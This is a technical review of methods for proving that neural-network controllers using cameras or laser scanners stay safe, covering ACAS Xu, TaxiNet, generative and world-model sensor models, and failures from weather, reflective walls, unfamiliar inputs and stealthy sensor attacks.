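The canyon method designs safe switching surfaces first and then trains a sensor classifier to reproduce them. An engineer can instead train a controller with any method and then try to prove that the finished loop is safe. This requires tracking the state through the sensor, the controller and the dynamics. The controller is a known network and the dynamics are often a few equations, so the sensor is usually the hardest part to model.

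### Aircraft collision avoidance with exact states

An influential early case avoided the sensor problem by assuming that the controller knows the state exactly. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For each encounter with another aircraft, it issues one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. An early prototype stored its policy in a large lookup table, which its developers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions.

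One method divides the states into cells and rounds each state to a fixed point in its cell before passing it to a network. All states in a cell then get the same advisory if they share the same previous advisory and the same time until the aircraft reach the same height. Running the network once therefore gives the advisory for the whole cell, however large the network is.

Bak and Tran searched backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these states into about 1.27 million pieces. Under a fixed advisory the motion is linear, so a matrix gives the exact set of states one second earlier. The algorithm keeps only the cells of that set in which the network would have issued the advisory, then goes back another second. It stops when no earlier states remain, or when it reaches a state more than 60,760 feet from the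 intruder, where encounters begin.

The assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also caused collisions when Bak and Tran replayed these encounters. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network.

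Random testing found few of these failures. When the two simulated aircraft were always at the same height, an average of about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters ended in a collision. Across 150 million such simulations, the aircraft following the advisories never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

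When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system passed, in a proof that took 32 minutes. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so an operator would have to install the rounding step too. It also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the motion between checks.

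### Why images need a sensor model

Dividing the inputs into cells does not work for images. A common benchmark for taxiing aircraft uses images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but splitting each pixel's brightness range in two gives $2^{128}$ cells, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Almost none of them contain an image of a runway, and nobody can specify which ones do.

A sensor model $g(x, z)$ avoids this by generating the measurement from the state $x$ and a few numbers $z$ for whatever else can vary, such as the light. Joined to the controller $C$, it gives a function

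$$C(g(x, z))$$

with only a handful of inputs, which a verifier can divide into cells. The result applies to the real system if

$$H(x, e) \in \{g(x, z) : z \in Z\} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } e \text{ considered},$$

where $e$ stands for the real surroundings and $Z$ is the range of $z$ in the proof. This is a conformance condition like the one in a perception contract, but for measurements instead of perception outputs.

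### Range scans from geometry

For a laser scanner in a known building, geometry supplies the model. Suppose a beam leaves position $p$ in a fixed direction $u$ and hits a wall on the line $a \cdot w = b$. The distance $r$ it travels satisfies $a \cdot (p + ru) = b$, so

$$r = \frac{b - a \cdot p}{a \cdot u}.$$

This is affine in $p$ as long as the beam keeps hitting the same wall. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) divide the floor into regions within which every beam does so in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*. They draw a line from each corner of an obstacle backwards along each beam direction, and these lines form the borders between regions. A beam's reading may jump when the robot crosses a line and the beam slips off the corner, so jumps occur only at the borders.

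The method applies to a robot with linear dynamics and a ReLU network that computes its control input from a sensor scan. For each pair of regions, two solvers determine whether the robot can move from one to the other in one step. A Boolean solver proposes which neurons are active, and a convex solver checks whether any position in the starting region is consistent with the proposal. The algorithm then marks the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe and repeatedly adds every region from which the robot can enter an unsafe one, until the unsafe set stops growing. The robot cannot move from the remaining regions into the unsafe set, so they form an invariant set for the discrete-time model.

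The canyon vehicle does not fit this scheme directly, because its beams turn with it. In a straight canyon with vertical walls a distance $w$ from the path, a beam at an angle $\theta$ to the left of the vehicle's nose hits the left wall after

$$r = \frac{w - d}{\sin(\psi + \theta)}.$$

This is affine in the offset $d$ but not in the heading $\psi$, so a verifier would have to bound it over small intervals of heading. The proof depends on an accurate map, so a new boulder would invalidate the proof.

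### Error statistics for a taxiing aircraft

Another approach replaces the camera and the perception network with a table of how often the network is wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's offset and heading as continuous values. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned it into a classifier by grouping these values into a few classes, and used a discrete controller.

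They ran the network on 11,108 images with known states and counted the results in a confusion matrix. For the three heading classes, the counts are:

| True class | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each prediction. For an aircraft in class 2, for example, the prediction is right only 52% of the time. Together with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, these probabilities define a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between finitely many states. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

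The size of the chain does not depend on the size of the network or the images, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the counts. One error has a count of zero in the table and is therefore impossible in the model, although zero errors in 2,101 images are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. For this reason, Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the final probability. They add a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be unreliable and takes a new image each time. About 82% of the images pass, and the system stops after too many rejections in a row.

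The chain also draws errors independently at each step, given the aircraft's state. But consecutive images share the same light, so errors can come in runs. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway after five wrong estimates in a row, and the network is wrong 10% of the time in bright light and 50% in the dark. If half of all trips are in the dark, the pooled error rate is 30%, which gives a 0.24% chance of five errors in five images. Treating bright and dark trips separately gives 1.6%, more than six times as much. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) separates the two for TaxiNet by building one matrix from bright images and another from dark ones.

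Such a calculation estimates the risk of leaving the safe set, whereas invariance requires that no trajectory ever leaves it. If errors can eventually carry the aircraft off the taxiway from every state in a finite Markov chain, it will leave at some time with probability 1, however rare the errors are.

### Images from a generator with a noise input

The model has to generate images to cover every image a camera might deliver in a given state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's offset $p$ and heading $\theta$, plus two random numbers for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.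 The researchers trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They then trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate the generator, because verification tools could not handle the original.

The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and its perception network estimates $p$ and $\theta$ from the image. The steering angle is $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$, computed from the estimates, so the action is continuous. Katz and colleagues divide the states into cells and use a verification tool to bound the steering angles possible in each cell over all noise values. This gives the set of cells that the aircraft can reach next. They then compute

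$$F(c) = \max_{c'} F(c'),$$

where $c'$ ranges over the possible next cells and $F = 1$ for unsafe cells. Cells that still have $F = 0$ when the calculation ends can never lead to an unsafe cell. Like the backward search for the laser scanner, this calculation has no time limit. It showed that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image that the generator can produce.

Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers real images by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, which they call recall. A generator will almost never reproduce a real image exactly, and the proof does not cover an image that is merely close to a generated one.

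The range of the noise also affects the result. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with noise values between −1 and 1, but later work on the benchmark gives the range as −0.8 to 0.8. A proof over the smaller range covers only 64% of the noise combinations used in training. The right range is not obvious, because the noise values do not correspond to any physical quantity.

Cai, Fan and Bak later studied a harder benchmark, in which a car has to brake in time to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they treated the generator, controller and dynamics as one large network and analysed several time steps at once, which avoided some of the error from bounding each part separately. Their method still left 38% of the starting states undecided for the version with grey images.

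### A deterministic world model

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty to the noise input, so they remove it. A world model is a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe. Theirs only generates the image for a given state. Three fully connected layers turn two state variables into a 12-by-12 map with three channels, and three more layers enlarge it to a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image.

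For a real image $I$ and a generated image $\hat{I}$, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i\,(\hat{I}_i - I_i)^2 + \lambda\,\|C(\hat{I}) - C(I)\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels. The weights $w_i$ are large for pixels that matter to the controller, which Geng and colleagues identify by covering small patches of the image and recording how much the action changes. The second term penalizes generated images that lead to a different action. It matters most in MountainCar, where a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Without this term, the simulated trajectories differed from the real ones by about 3% of the state range, and with it by 0.07%. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the model learns to imitate the controller's responses instead of the camera.

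Verification starts with a cell of initial states. At each of 20 time steps, the algorithm bounds the actions the controller can take anywhere in the current box of states, then computes a new box containing all possible next states. It uses the sequence of boxes to calculate an interval for the margin by which the system satisfies the required property. If the whole interval is non-negative, the property holds for the cell, and if it is all negative, the property fails. Otherwise the cell is undecided and the algorithm splits it.

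The algorithm chooses how to split a cell based on why the cell is undecided. A statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulations predicts the border where the property starts to fail. If that border crosses a cell, the algorithm cuts the cell to separate the two sides. Other cells are undecided because the boxes are too loose. The algorithm tries halving each of these cells along every state variable, simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half, and picks the variable for which the actions differ most. This can reveal the influence of a variable that the camera does not show, such as velocity, because velocity changes the later images.

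Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks. With the same verifier, the intervals were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. On CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, halving every variable left 21.88% of the initial set undecided after 800 seconds, while the new splitting rule left 8.18%. On the braking task, which also has four variables, the rule reduced the undecided share from 80.55% to 55.55%.

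The intervals are narrower partly because a model that draws one image per state cannot represent changes in the light, so they would also be narrow in a place where the light varies. On these benchmarks, the deterministic images were closer to the real ones than the GAN's were, which justifies the simplification there. The proofs also cover only a short time, which for CartPole is the first 0.4 seconds, in steps of 0.02 seconds.

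### A stochastic world model

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie it to physical quantities. In their model of the braking car's colour camera, $z$ is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse map, and three further layers enlarge it to 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's altitude enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel $h$ of the last map:

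$$h \;\longmapsto\; (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z).$$

The functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are affine, and a second adjustment of the same form acts on the image itself. The state therefore determines the shapes in the image, and the sun can change only their brightness and colour.

The training data came from 240 simulated drives, each with a fixed sun altitude. The loss combines pixel errors with a measure of structural similarity and does not involve the controller. The model has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. The proof allows any sun altitude at each step, so it also covers the realistic case of a constant altitude.

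The verification procedure divides the initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and applies a series of tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. It simulates 5,000 random trajectories from each cell and marks the cell as unsafe if any of them hits the obstacle.
2. It bounds the reachable states step by step, and splits the cell into smaller ones if the bounds are too loose.
3. It bounds several steps at once, which preserves the relationship between the states at different times.
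4. It takes the bound at an intermediate step and calculates backwards from the collision to show that the two sets cannot meet in the remaining time.

Akinwande and colleagues first applied the procedure to the GAN that Cai, Fan and Bak had used for grey images.

| Camera model | Procedure | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
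| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The procedure resolved all of the 38% that the earlier work had left undecided. The camera model was the same, so this improvement is due to the procedure rather than to world models. The backward calculation alone proved 3,774 cells safe. Nobody had reported a result for the colour version at this control rate. There, the procedure decided over 80% of the cells and had not yet analysed most of the rest.

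Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's limited braking. The modelled car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so no controller can stop it in time when the distance is below $v^2/15.86$. By this report's own calculation, this applies to about 32% of the initial set, and the procedure found 35% of the cells unsafe. The procedure also marks a whole cell as unsafe when only part of it is, so few of the failures are due to the controller itself.

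For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. The convolutional network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, versus 0.17 metres for a network of the original type and size. In 10 hours of computing, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the more accurate one. The generated colour images differed from the simulator's by 12% of the brightness range (root-mean-square error). They state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera, and they do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error.

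### From a finite horizon to invariance

These methods differ in how long their proofs apply and in what the controller can do.

| Work | Sensor model | Actions | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | None, exact state | Five advisories | Unlimited |
| Sun and colleagues | Geometry of range scans | Continuous | Unlimited |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Error statistics | Discrete | Unlimited, but only a probability |
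| Katz and colleagues | GAN | Continuous | Unlimited |
| Geng and colleagues | Deterministic world model | Continuous | 20 steps |
| Akinwande and colleagues | GAN or stochastic world model | Continuous | 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds |

Safety over a finite horizon can be much weaker than invariance. Under the canyon's data-only classifier, the vehicle moves outward at no more than 0.13 m/s in a straight canyon. Every vehicle that starts in $S$ with $|d| \le 0.3$ m therefore stays in $S$ for at least 1.5 seconds, so a proof of safety over 1.5 seconds would succeed, yet almost all of these vehicles eventually leave $S$. The braking car's task, by contrast, ends when the car stops. A cell passes only if the car stops before the obstacle, so the result has no time limit as long as the car then stays stopped.

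For a task that continues, an additional condition turns a finite proof into an unlimited one. Let $I$ be a set of starting states inside $S$, and let $R_t(I)$ contain every state that the modelled system can reach from $I$ after $t$ steps, for all values of $z$. Suppose that for some fixed number of steps $N$,

$$R_t(I) \subseteq S \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le N, \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_N(I) \subseteq I.$$

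After $N$ steps the system is back in $I$ and has not left $S$ at any step. The same argument applies to every later block of $N$ steps. The states visited, $R_0(I) \cup \dots \cup R_{N-1}(I)$, form an invariant set inside $S$. If $I$ is $S$ itself, one step is enough, and the condition becomes the discrete-time test for invariance. If the state can leave $S$ between steps, the proof must also cover the motion between steps.

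The set $I$ need not be invariant. For example, suppose each step rotates the state by 90 degrees around the origin, $S$ is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and $I$ is a rectangle centered at the origin, 2 wide and 1 high. After one step the rectangle is 1 wide and 2 high, so it is not contained in $I$, but after two steps it equals $I$ again. The condition therefore holds with $N = 2$, and the invariant set is the cross formed by the two rectangles.

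The condition is harder to prove than finite-horizon safety because the bounds on the reachable states get looser with every step, and at step $N$ they have to fit inside the starting set $I$, not just the safe set $S$. Whether the proof is possible also depends on the choice of $I$. In the CartPole test, the pole always starts with a tilt of 0.06 to 0.12 radians to one side, so a controller that brings it upright takes it out of $I$. A proof of return would need a starting set that includes the upright position.

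### One step for the canyon classifier

For a classifier with a few fixed actions, the one-step version may be easier to check than a long trajectory. What follows is an original combination of the methods above with the allowed actions $A(x)$, and nobody appears to have tested it on the canyon vehicle. Given a model $g$ of the laser scanner, the verifier divides $S$ into cells. For each cell $Q$ it has to show that

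$$C_Y(g(x, z)) \in A(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in Q \text{ and } z \in Z.$$

Katz and colleagues note that earlier work on discrete actions used verification tools to check whether an action is possible in a region. A label is impossible in a cell if the verifier can show that its score is always lower than some other label's. If the condition holds for every cell, $S$ is invariant for the modelled scanner. Errors do not accumulate because the proof covers a single decision.

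In a straight canyon, where all three actions are allowed in most of $S$, the verifier only has to examine cells that touch the narrow strips along the edges. To allow for an imperfect scanner model, it can test every scan within a distance $\eta$ of a modelled one, not just the modelled scans. The engineer can estimate $\eta$ by comparing recorded scans with the nearest modelled ones, as in the recall measurement for runway images, but a finite number of recordings cannot show that every future scan will be that close.

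## Where real sensors break the assumptions

The proofs so far treat a reading as a function of the state, $y = H(x)$, and rely on recordings or a model to describe $H$. They assume that nothing but the state affects the reading, that the vehicle operates in conditions like the recorded ones, that the sensor works and that nobody tampers with it. Fog, a polished metal door, an unfamiliar obstacle and an attacker each break one of these assumptions. Engineers have ways to address each problem, but most only make the vehicle less likely to leave $S$. The calculations for the canyon vehicle below are original to this report.

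### Fog, rain and darkness

If the surroundings $e$ also affect the reading, then $y = H(x, e)$, and one reading can come from many different states. For a set $E$ of possible surroundings, these states are

$$X(y) = \{x \in S : H(x, e) = y \ \text{ for some } e \in E\}.$$

As before, a classifier without memory needs one action that is allowed in every state in $X(y)$. For example, a car 20 metres ahead in fog may look like a car 40 metres ahead in clear air. Braking is safe, and therefore allowed, in both cases, although the driver sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

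Miao and colleagues use this idea to correct a perception system while it runs. A perception contract $M$ gives the outputs that perception may produce in each state, and they invert it to get the states that could have produced a given output:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

They pick the riskiest state in this set that also lies in the invariant set, and the controller acts as if the system were there. The risk ranking has to meet a strict condition. If $x_1$ is at least as risky as $x_2$, every input that keeps the system in the invariant set from $x_1$ must also do so from $x_2$. Their proof is then short. If the contract holds, the true state is in $M^{-1}(y)$ and is no riskier than the chosen one, so any input that is safe for the chosen state is also safe for the true state.

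The tests used a driving simulator, in which a car follows a lane behind another vehicle. Neural networks find the lane and the other vehicle in the camera image. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the controller received exact values, but with camera perception only the nine in clear weather were safe. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the correction made 33 of them safe. In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with exact values.

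Miao and colleagues checked the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set. Sorting their results by steering controller shows that perception was not the only factor:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

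The camera, the weather and the learned sets were the same for all three controllers. A controller influences which states the car visits, which affects how often the predicted set misses the true state. Some controllers may also recover better from a miss.

The proof doesn't explain the 33 successes either. Miao and colleagues trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of states and outputs instead of computing $M^{-1}$ from a contract. The network draws several possible states for each output, and their spread serves as the predicted set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. A drive with a few hundred readings will almost certainly include some misses, so most of the successful drives probably broke the proof's assumption as well.

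A separate problem is that states cannot always be ranked by risk. They can be for braking, because an input that is safe at a short distance is also safe at a longer one. In steering, however, a sharp right turn can keep a car at the left edge in its lane but take a car at the right edge out of it, so neither state can rank above the other. The condition in the proof therefore fails for lane keeping, although this does no harm as long as all the states in $M^{-1}(y)$ are on the same side of the lane.

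A classifier with a few fixed actions can check each action against every state in the predicted set and choose one that all of them allow, so it does not need a ranking. In a straight canyon, at least one of the two turns is allowed in all of these states unless the set contains headings near both +90 and −90 degrees. Choosing such an action would restore the proof for any weather in which the predicted set always contains the true state, but with sets learned from data it only lowers the risk.

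### Reflective walls

A laser scanner emits its own light, so darkness matters less to it, but it depends on surfaces that reflect its beam back. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested how a verified controller behaves when some surfaces do not reflect the beam back. Their one-tenth-scale racing car drove through hallways with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 m/s. A neural network received the scan ten times a second and set the steering angle.

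They modelled the scanner from the geometry of the walls and trained a dozen networks in simulation. They then used a verification tool to check that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. The tool could handle about 40 beams, while the real scanner has 1,081. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The sensor model was harder to handle, because a beam near a corner may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow both cases. A beam almost parallel to a wall also makes the bounds loose, since a tiny change in the car's heading greatly changes the beam's length.

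The team then drove the real car. With all reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe, and faulty laser readings caused the crashes in the rest. In the unmodified hallway, the car crashed more often because the readings were consistently wrong. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the real environment is similar to the model. But all the networks performed about equally well in the covered hallway, so those runs are not evidence that a verified network is safer than an unverified one.

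*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how the faults appear in the data. A metallic surface reflects the beam away, so the scan shows a gap where there is a wall. This error is dangerous for a vehicle that steers towards open space.

The canyon vehicle shows how much damage one beam can do. Suppose the walls are vertical and 1 metre from the path on each side. The vehicle knows its heading and estimates its offset from two beams, one pointing left and one pointing right. At $d = 0.4$ m with a heading of zero, the left beam should read 0.6 metres and the right beam 1.4 metres. Half the difference gives the offset. If the left wall is polished metal and the beam returns its maximum range of 5 metres, the estimate becomes

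$$\hat{d} = \frac{1.4 - 5}{2} = -1.8 \text{ m}.$$

The classifier with tilt $k = 0.62$ then turns the vehicle left, towards the undetected wall. The vehicle starts to fly forward at a heading of about 34 degrees and leaves $S$ about 0.4 seconds later. The false reading shifts $\psi + kd$ by almost 1.4, but the margin band tolerates a shift of only 0.05. Averaging over several scans does not help, because the metal wall causes the same error in each one.

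A verifier could include such faults in the sensor model, so that a successful proof would cover them. If up to three of 21 beams might return the maximum range, the verifier would have to check 1,562 combinations of working and faulty beams for every set of states. The proof would also require a controller that stays safe under those faults. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes by adding typical fault patterns to their simulation, but they could not train a network that coped with them. Covering the reflective surfaces lowers the risk by making the hallway more like the model, but their crashes show that it did not remove every fault.

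### Bounds measured where the robot works

An engineer can measure how large the perception errors are where the robot will operate and plan for errors of that size, instead of predicting every fault. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that use camera images and tests the method on a real robot.

A pretrained vision network and a small trained network $p$ reduce each image to a few numbers that should equal a linear function $Cx$ of the state. For recorded pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the error is

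$$r_i = \|p(y_i) - C x_i\|_\infty,$$

which is the largest error among those numbers. Leeman and colleagues fit a polynomial $b(x)$ that lies above nearly all the errors and can be larger in places where the camera sees less. The planner then chooses a route together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. It computes a tube around the route that contains every trajectory possible with errors up to $b(x)$ and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. It can also choose a detour through places where the camera is more accurate.

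They measured how often the bound held at 500 random states in a simulated car park:

| Samples used to fit the bound | States where the bound held |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 250 | 97.4% |
| 500 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 99% |

A few hundred recordings provide most of the benefit, and increasing the number from 500 to 1,500 made no visible difference. According to Leeman and colleagues, a robot that moves to a new environment can keep its perception network and needs only a new bound.

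In the hardware test, a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, drove around the furniture in an office to a target about 3.4 metres away. The team trained the small network on 1,096 images taken in varying light and used a constant error bound of 0.05, which held for 99.8% of the readings along the route. In all three runs, the robot stayed inside the computed tube and hit nothing.

Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all three runs. The error bound is also not quite guaranteed to hold. The plan has 60 steps, so if each reading independently had a 0.2% chance of exceeding the bound, about 11% of runs would include at least one such error. Most of these errors would probably do no harm, but the proof does not cover them.

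The paper reports no runs of competing controllers on the robot, so its comparisons of safety rates come from simulation. In the car-park test, which included an area the camera could barely see, the new controller violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs. A controller that assumed perfect perception did so in 6.5%, and one that sought better views but kept no safety margin did so in 55.9%. With a simulated quadrotor, neither the new controller nor the one that assumed perfect perception had any violations, so the advantage depends on the task. In a test with simulated laser scans, the new method was safe in every run, compared with a published rate of 93% for an earlier method.

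The violations in the car park could not have happened if the safety proof had been valid. The error bound did not hold everywhere, and the planner ignored the error from approximating the car's motion as linear. Either could have caused the violations. The method proves safety for a fixed period if the bounds are correct, and the measured coverage only estimates how often they are. That estimate applies to the conditions of the recordings. A burnt-out lamp or new furniture could change the errors without changing the bound.

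### Inputs unlike the training data

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, try to adjust the bound as soon as the input looks unfamiliar. A second program gives each reading an uncertainty score $U(y)$, which should be low for readings like the training data and high for others. Before deployment, they compare the errors of the perception network with the scores on recorded data. For each state variable $j$, they compute the worst ratio:

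$$\varphi_j = \max_i \frac{|\hat{x}_{j}(y_i) - x_{i,j}|}{U(y_i)}.$$

In operation, the assumed error is

$$\epsilon(y) = \|\varphi\|\,U(y).$$

If a new reading has twice the usual score, the assumed error is also twice the usual. This assumed error replaces the fixed error bound in Dean and colleagues' strengthened barrier condition, so the vehicle keeps a larger safety margin when perception is uncertain.

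The experiments tested two ways to compute the score. The first uses a deep ensemble of five networks trained from different starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. The second, SCOD, needs only one network. It measures how much the network's output for a new input depends on parameters that had little effect on its outputs for the training data.

In simulation, a racing car had to drive past an obstacle that it detected by laser scanner. The perception network had seen only circles with a radius of at most 0.5 metres. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. Each controller drove 1,000 times:

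| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | True distance within the assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Adaptive margin, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

A four-legged robot with a camera gave a similar result. In a simulated scene with contrast as low as in dense fog and an unfamiliar obstacle shape, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with the margin.

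The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with a safety proof. With SCOD, the true distance was outside the assumed error range almost 80% of the time, yet the car never collided. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage is not their goal. One possible explanation is that the column counts errors in both directions, and underestimating the distance to an obstacle only makes the car turn away too early. It also helped that the controller had the radius of the circle enclosing each obstacle, even for new kinds of obstacles.

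The calibration method weakens the margin further. Yun and Azizan discard recordings with unusually low or high scores before computing the worst ratio. For SCOD on the racing car, this removed 15% of the recordings. The discarded recordings include cases where the network was wrong but the score was low, and these are where the margin is most likely to be too small. When they kept all the recordings, the distance ratio more than doubled, and the car reached the goal in only 28.3% of runs and got stuck in the rest. Even then, the true distance was within the assumed error only 57% of the time.

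Their calculation resembles conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to build intervals with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. The guarantee holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and Yun and Azizan acknowledge that it fails for unfamiliar inputs. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs implies, with 95% confidence, a collision rate of at most 0.3% for obstacles and starting positions drawn in the same way, but gives no bound for untested kinds of obstacles. How much the adaptive margin lowers the risk from these obstacles depends on whether the uncertainty score rises when they appear.

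### Staying where perception works

A robot can also avoid unfamiliar readings by avoiding the places that produce them. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, construct a set of such safe positions for a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. They use the training images to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, then render the view from many possible positions. Each position gets one score for how close the target is to the centre of the image and another for how closely the vision network's representation of the view matches its representations of the training images. The product of these two scores is $h(x)$, and the recovery controller is supposed to keep the arm where $h$ is high enough.

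On a real robot arm that sorted sweets into a bin, the recovery controller raised the success rate from 50–70% to 82–87%, depending on the policy and the number of objects. In tests with unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances during the motion and new objects on the table, one policy's success rate rose from 42% to 84%.

What Ahmed and colleagues call an execution guarantee is that the policy achieves its own best success rate as long as the arm stays in the set. This is not a guarantee of success, since the arm still failed in at least 13% of runs. Their formulas for the set and the controller also contain errors. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so $h$ is never negative, and the printed definition of the set, $h(x) \ge 0$, includes every position. The printed constraint on the recovery controller is

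$$\nabla h(x) \cdot u \le \alpha h(x).$$

Under this condition, the arm can move outward but not inward where $h = 0$, which is the opposite of Nagumo's condition. The correct form is $\nabla h(x) \cdot u \ge -\alpha h(x)$. The improvement in the experiments suggests the program used a suitable threshold and the correct sign.

The idea of a smaller set is sound even so, and for the canyon vehicle it can repair a gap in the 2021 experiment, whose scans came only from a unit square of states. If the square was centred on the origin, the vehicle could be restricted to it:

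$$S' = \{(\psi, d) : |d| \le 0.5 \text{ m},\ |\psi| \le 0.5\}.$$

The classifier must now keep the heading within 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, as well as keeping the vehicle away from the walls. In a bend, forward flight can increase the heading, so the vehicle has to turn right everywhere on the edge $\psi = 0.5$. Together with the condition at $d = 0.5$, this gives

$$2(c + \Delta) \le k \le 1 - 2(c + \Delta).$$

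The original switching angle of 15 degrees is too large for any $k$ to satisfy both inequalities. Both hold when the switching angle is $c = 0.19$ (about 11 degrees), the margin is $\Delta = 0.05$ and the tilt is $k = 0.5$. With these values, $S'$ is invariant for the modelled vehicle even in bends.

The vehicle then never needs a label for a scan from outside the recorded square, but it must start with a heading of at most 29 degrees. The scan classifier still has to produce permitted labels for scans that fall between the recorded ones. Restricting the states also doesn't help when the surroundings change, because a new boulder or a wet wall can make the scan unfamiliar at every state in the square.

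### Altered sensor data

An attacker who controls the sensor data can choose errors far larger than any measured bound. The usual defence is an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when readings do not fit normal operation. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies the most such a detector can achieve.

An attack is called stealthy if no detector of any design can reliably distinguish it from normal operation. A detector has only the data it receives, so if the false data have almost the same statistical distribution as normal data, every test performs little better than guessing. A sequence of realistic images that shows the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position may be harder to detect than images with a visible patch or added noise.

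For systems with random disturbances and sensor noise, Khazraei and colleagues derive conditions under which an attacker can drive the system into an unsafe region without being detected. The danger is greatest if the system moves away from its target quickly when nothing corrects it. A controller that returns the system to its target quickly makes the attack easier to hide, because any initial mismatch between the false data and normal behaviour soon fades.

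The result assumes that the attacker knows how the system moves. The attacker may also have to alter data from other sensors, such as motion sensors, which could otherwise contradict the images. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that does not meet them is not proved secure.

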